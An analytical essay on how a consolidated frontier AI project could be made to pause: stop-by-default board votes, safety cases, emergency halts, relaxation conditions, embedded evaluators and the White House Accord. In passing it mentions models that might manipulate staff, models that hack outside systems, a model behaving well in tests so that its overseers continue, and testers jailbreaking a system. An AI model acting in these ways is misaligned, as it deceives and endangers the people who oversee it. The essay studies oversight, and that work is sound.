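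The loss of a rival therefore seems to hurt programmes that have few other supporters. This slightly strengthens the case for consolidation, because some of the political embarrassment in K comes from seeming to surrender to a competitor and would disappear along with R. But a frontier AI project would have other supporters, including customers, contractors in many regions and patients hoping for cures. It might also earn enough to need little public money, in which case a legislature that lost interest could not end it by cutting its funding.

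The founders of a consolidated AI project might deliberately protect it from legislatures. CERN's accelerator survived a rise in cost from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. Riordan partly credits CERN's council, which shields the laboratory from yearly funding battles. That protection helps when the aim is to finish a machine, but it would make an AI project harder for an alarmed parliament to stop, because there would be no annual vote like the one that ended the Superconducting Super Collider.

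### How the choice of cases biases the result

The research group AI Impacts, in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect others. Selfish members of an AI project would have to do something similar to pause.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

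- Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it very expensive, which costs them $1–10 billion and thousands of lives a year.
- Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, but ethical rules and review boards stood in the way.

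These are rough estimates, and Korzekwa doubts that the temptation was always as large as they suggest. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with everyone else, and a vaccine maker could not have collected most of the value of the lives saved. Korzekwa considers this the strongest reason to doubt that the cases show real restraint. Members of an AI project could keep much more of the gain.

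AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites the same cases as long-term pauses achieved through existing institutions. The cases show that such pauses are possible, but not how common they are, because the group chose them as examples of restraint. Someone could argue the opposite just as easily by collecting only technologies that governments rushed into.

Maas worries about the reverse bias, that people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. When a government gives up a technology because of its risks, historians may later assume that it would never have worked. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, but says many need much more analysis.

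Looking only at halted programmes can also distort the comparison between cost and danger as reasons for stopping. Suppose that 80 programmes run over budget and governments stop 8 of them. Insiders warn of danger in another 20, and governments stop 4. A list of the halts would contain twice as many for cost as for danger, even though warnings led to a halt 20% of the time and overruns only 10%. Testing the hypothesis would therefore require counting the ignored warnings too, many of which are in classified files or known only to people who never spoke up.

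Nuclear weapons programmes provide the most nearly complete set of cases, because historians have counted those that failed as well as those that succeeded. According to Verfassungsblog, governments undertook or considered about 31–38 programmes, most of which ended without a bomb. Ten countries have built one, so roughly 70% gave up, a much higher share than the famous cases suggest. But many of them gave up under pressure from the United States or in return for its protection, and a worldwide AI project would have no outside power to apply pressure or offer protection.

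The six American cases have a similar weakness. They are well documented and mostly famous, and five of them are halts. Including more programmes that continued despite warnings would make restraint look rarer, while including forgotten programmes that governments dropped would make it look more common, though governments probably dropped those because of cost.

Maas points to several conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back, such as a long and uncertain path with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. AI mostly lacked these in 2022. Consolidation would put AI under a single institution, and public opinion has since turned against fast development. But frontier models already make money, so a project would earn revenue from each step while people debated the next one.

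Partial restraint may also achieve less for AI than it did for other technologies. Korzekwa notes that the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many has about half the risk. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a pause that exempted about half the projects, as the one on virus experiments did, might offer very little protection.

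## Rules that would make stopping the default

Most pressures on a project favour continuing work that is already under way. Founders could counter them with rules that halt work unless the people in charge agree to continue. The American pause on virus experiments worked partly this way, since it lasted until officials had a new policy.

### A pause protocol for a national project

In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse designed a set of such rules for an AGI project run by the US government. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders roughly once a quarter, each time they scaled up training by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Developers already had scaling rules of this kind. OpenAI's framework called for tests at every doubling of effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips), Anthropic's at every fourfold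 increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

The project would also set danger thresholds at which work had to stop. An ability would have to be reported well before it reached its threshold, so that leaders had time to prepare. Researchers would need to develop "limit evals", which test whether a model could cause large-scale damage, for example by guiding an amateur through making and releasing a bioweapon. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should also pause if good enough tests can't be developed quickly, which would make ambiguous evidence a reason to stop.

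In an emergency, any technical employee could immediately halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, the only other person needed to carry out the halt. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within the hour, the employee might have to justify the halt to the teams responsible for compliance and risk monitoring. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to extend the pause or resume training. The president could also order a halt.

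At Toyota, anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. AI developers may need a similar rule. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the employees who gave those warnings had been able to stop work themselves, they might not have done so, but they would not have had to persuade an executive first.

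A stricter rule would apply to planned steps. The project would need the board's approval before and after the main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access to data, computing power or other systems. At each of these checkpoints, technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. If they could not make one, or if a supermajority of the board did not approve it, the project would not proceed.

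Nuclear regulators use a similar approach. A reactor's designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The AI Futures Project's proposed cap of 1% a month would allow a yearly risk more than 1,000 times as high, for a much worse accident. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's. It might require a thorough understanding of a model's internal workings or a mathematical proof that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore concludes that a project following this standard would probably have to pause at some point.

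### Seven votes to continue or seven to stop

The default can greatly change how often a project continues. Suppose a board of nine needs seven votes to act, and each member independently has a 60% chance of favouring continuing. If stopping is the default and continuing takes seven votes, the project continues 23% of the time. If continuing is the default and stopping takes seven votes, it continues 97.5% of the time.

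The other 74% of the time, neither side has seven votes, so the default applies. A simple majority of five would vote to continue 73% of the time.

Real board members would read the same reports and talk to each other, so their views would be correlated. If they always agreed, the project would continue 60% of the time under either rule, so the default would make no difference. More realistically, the evidence might look reassuring half the time, when each member would have a 90% chance of wanting to continue, and alarming the other half, when each would have a 30% chance. Each member would still want to continue 60% of the time on average.

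| Members' views | Project continues if seven votes are needed to continue | Project continues if seven votes are needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 60% each | 23% | 97.5% |
| Evidence looks reassuring, 90% each | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Evidence looks alarming, 30% each | 0.4% | 54% |
| Average of reassuring and alarming evidence | 48% | 77% |
| All members always agree | 60% | 60% |

The default matters most when the evidence is alarming but some members still doubt it. A board that needs seven of its nine votes to stop would then continue more than half the time, although most of its members would usually want to stop. The default's main weakness is that it hardly matters when the evidence looks reassuring. If a model has learned to behave well in tests, the same misleading result could persuade all nine members to continue.

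Changing the default would also shift power between countries. If Forethought's allied project needed two-thirds of the votes to continue, the United States, with 52% of them, could still stop it alone but would need partners to keep it going.

### The Nunn-McCurdy law

The United States already has a rule that makes stopping the default for some weapons programmes. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, which Congress first passed in 1982, a cost overrun is critical if the cost per weapon rises at least 25% above the current baseline estimate or 50% above the original one. The Secretary of Defense must then end the programme unless the Pentagon certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. Congress made this presumption of termination explicit in 2009.

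The Pentagon has ended only a handful of programmes after a critical overrun, including a naval missile defence system in 2001, a reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, a new presidential helicopter in 2009, and a radio for army vehicles in 2011. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, counted 74 breaches of the law in 47 programmes between 1997 and early 2011, many of them below the critical level.

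The largest recent case is Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the ageing Minuteman III. The Air Force reported a critical overrun in January 2024. By July the estimated cost had reached about $141 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, and the Pentagon certified that the programme should continue. The Pentagon also withdrew an earlier approval for engineering development and ordered a restructuring, which it expected to delay the missile by several years.

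The law therefore seems much better at forcing a review than at ending a programme. This is partly because the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to save it, and its signature is much easier to get than seven votes on an independent board. But the small number of cancellations may understate the law's effect, since managers might control costs or drop a weak programme to avoid a breach. A cost overrun also isn't evidence that a weapon is dangerous to its owner. And Sentinel had active rivals in Russia and China, whereas a consolidated AI project with a global monopoly would have none.

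Still, the AI project's leaders could easily treat safety cases as the Pentagon treats certification. They would know before each review that the members wanted the next model, and might come to see the safety case as paperwork needed to get it. They could also raise the thresholds. Pentagon managers used to avoid breaches by resetting a programme's baseline to a higher cost, so in 2005 Congress added the comparison with the original estimate. An AI project could similarly keep its original thresholds on record and require an explanation whenever a model passed one, even if the board had since raised it.

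### How a pause ends

If stopping is the default, members will want to know what would let them start again. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for an agreed condition for loosening a limit. The main example is a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The cap would rise in steps as conditions were met. The eight international agreements that Finke surveyed give little guidance, because none specifies a result that would end the whole agreement. They deal mostly with countries that want to leave early.

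A good relaxation condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen. It should also be verifiable, so that everyone can agree whether it has been met. These aims often conflict. Anyone can check a date on a calendar, but the date says nothing about whether researchers have made AI safer. An expert panel could weigh much more of the evidence, but governments might dispute its answer. Finke grades several options:

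| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium |

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a year of research makes the next model safe. A one-year limit on the pause would restart unsafe work 70% of the time. A panel that judged correctly 80% of the time would do so only 14% of the time, and it would wrongly prolong the pause 6% of the time. But a member that disliked the panel's answer could always say that the answer was one of its mistakes.

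Finke's medium grade for the absence of incidents seems generous, because good behaviour by existing models is weak evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident on purpose.

Even a precise technical test can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They often got harmful output, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition for restarting had been that no tester could succeed on all ten, the system would have met it until more people tried.

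Finke gives accuracy more weight than verifiability, assuming that governments willing to sign such an agreement would take the danger seriously. The recommended agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or to end them.

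Finke does not specify what would happen if the members agreed on neither. If the limits then lapsed, the default would switch from stopping to continuing just when the members were most divided. A treaty could avoid this by keeping the limits in force until enough members voted to loosen them. But a few members could then prolong a pause for years after it had stopped being useful.

Regular reviews would help prevent that, but they could also weaken a cautious rule. Suppose the nine-member board votes every three months on whether to restart, with the same independent 60% chances each time. It would have a 65% chance of restarting within a year, even if nobody had learned anything new. Real members would change their minds less often, so the true figure would be lower. The project could reduce the problem by allowing another vote only when the technical teams had new evidence, and by letting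 the risk-monitoring team decide what counted as new.

If a pause were set to last until a global AI project was created, creating the project would end that pause. The project would still have to decide when to begin and end its own.

### Evaluators inside the developers

A safety case is worth more if someone who didn't write it checks the evidence. Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside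 AI companies with the same access as employees.

Anthropic has started to allow this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators were involved and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

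METR's earlier work suggests that outsiders can be critical. According to its list of updates, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose results METR considered weak evidence.

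METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, is more favourable. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and whether they had matters more for a pause.

METR published this on 5 November, almost four months after the date in question. Under a strict default-to-stop rule, a credible dispute over a threshold would halt work until somebody resolved it. Here, the halt might have been a false alarm, since both sides thought the risk was low. But a four-month review is too slow to protect a project that keeps training while it waits.

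Anthropic can also limit what the public learns, as it did when it redacted parts of METR's October assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This is a useful safeguard because readers at least know that something important is missing, though they still can't check it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and has close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Bank supervisors get their authority from the law, unlike the embedded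 evaluators Amodei had compared to them.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is convincing. Its ties to Anthropic matter too, but METR's public criticism of the company is some evidence that those ties have not made it deferential. In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the developer could not withdraw.

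Consolidation would make such a right more important. METR can currently work with several developers, and if one shut it out, it could tell the public and keep evaluating the others. A consolidated project would be the only frontier developer in its territory, so an evaluator that offended it could lose access to every frontier model there. The founding treaty would therefore need to guarantee access and funding. Evaluators are also another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

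### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

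- internal controls on models' abilities and behaviour, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure the company fixes problems

These layers resemble parts of Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which also separates the people who manage risks from those who audit them. The accord extends outside evaluation to companies that had been less willing to accept it. But none of the four layers sets a threshold at which training must stop. When OpenAI signed, its most capable models were under the September training halt, which the company had ordered itself.

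The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The government had already begun its own voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, as of August, the government had not said whether it would publish the framework for these reviews. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what result, if any, would delay a model.

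### False alarms and sabotage

If any technical employee can stop a training run, some will do so by mistake. A project with 3,000 technical staff would have 300 false alarms a year if each person raised one every ten years. If reviewers cleared each alarm within an hour, the halts would take up about 3% of the year. They would cost about $700 million if each one idled an entire $100 billion cluster, and less if only one run stopped. If a tenth of the halts lasted a full day, the totals would rise to about 11% of the year and $2.4 billion.

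So a project could probably tolerate many short false alarms if its reviewers worked quickly. But if alarms were frequent, reviewers might start to assume that the next one was false, much as NASA's managers became used to falling foam. It seems at least as likely that employees would raise too few alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has often kept government employees from using existing channels for dissent, and suggests letting a representative argue the case so that the employee can stay anonymous.

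Someone with the power to halt training could also use it for sabotage, whether to help a foreign government or to keep the project from ever building AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises this risk and offers an alternative in which employees can only request a halt, but prefers immediate halts if danger could develop within hours. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage a saboteur could do. The project could also investigate anyone who repeatedly stopped work without good evidence, but it should not punish honest mistakes, or other staff would stop raising alarms.

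Board members could do more damage by using their votes as leverage. If continuing takes seven votes out of nine, any three members can block it. Three governments could use that power to demand money, chips or trade concessions while claiming to be concerned about safety. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would consist of technical experts who rule only on safety, which would make such bargaining harder. The rules could also require members to publish their objections and say what evidence would satisfy them. That would expose weak excuses, but a government could still find a plausible one.

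### Captured boards and rewritten rules

A supermajority rule protects much less if the project's leaders choose the board. In the earlier example, a nine-member board continues 23% of the time. If a president replaced three members with people who always voted to continue, the figure would rise to 54%. With five such members, it would be 82%.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests making appointments the way the United States does for the board that oversees safety at its nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates. Long, staggered terms would slow attempts to fill the board with loyalists. But many AI experts have worked for the developers or hope to, and these rules would not remove a shared belief that the next model is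 worth the risk. An international project could let governments outside it nominate some of the members.

Political leaders could also rewrite the rules. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, OpenAI announced changes to its framework, and a legislature can repeal any law it has passed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its legal authority, so that a president who disagreed with the board would have to either defy it openly or get Congress to change the law. Under a treaty, changing the rule could require every member's consent. Engineers could also build chips that stop training unless the board regularly renews their authorisation, though a determined government might get around that too.

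Such obstacles could still change the decision, because a leader would have to do something visible and controversial to keep the project going. Without the rule, a leader could ignore a warning by doing nothing. The rule would also reduce the embarrassment of stopping, which is part of K in the pause condition, because a leader could say the law required it.

The Nunn-McCurdy law is some evidence that inconvenient rules can last. It has survived for more than four decades under presidents of both parties, and Congress has strengthened it several times. However, it has rarely stopped anything the government badly wanted, so its survival is weak evidence that a rule would last if it stopped a frontier AI project for years.
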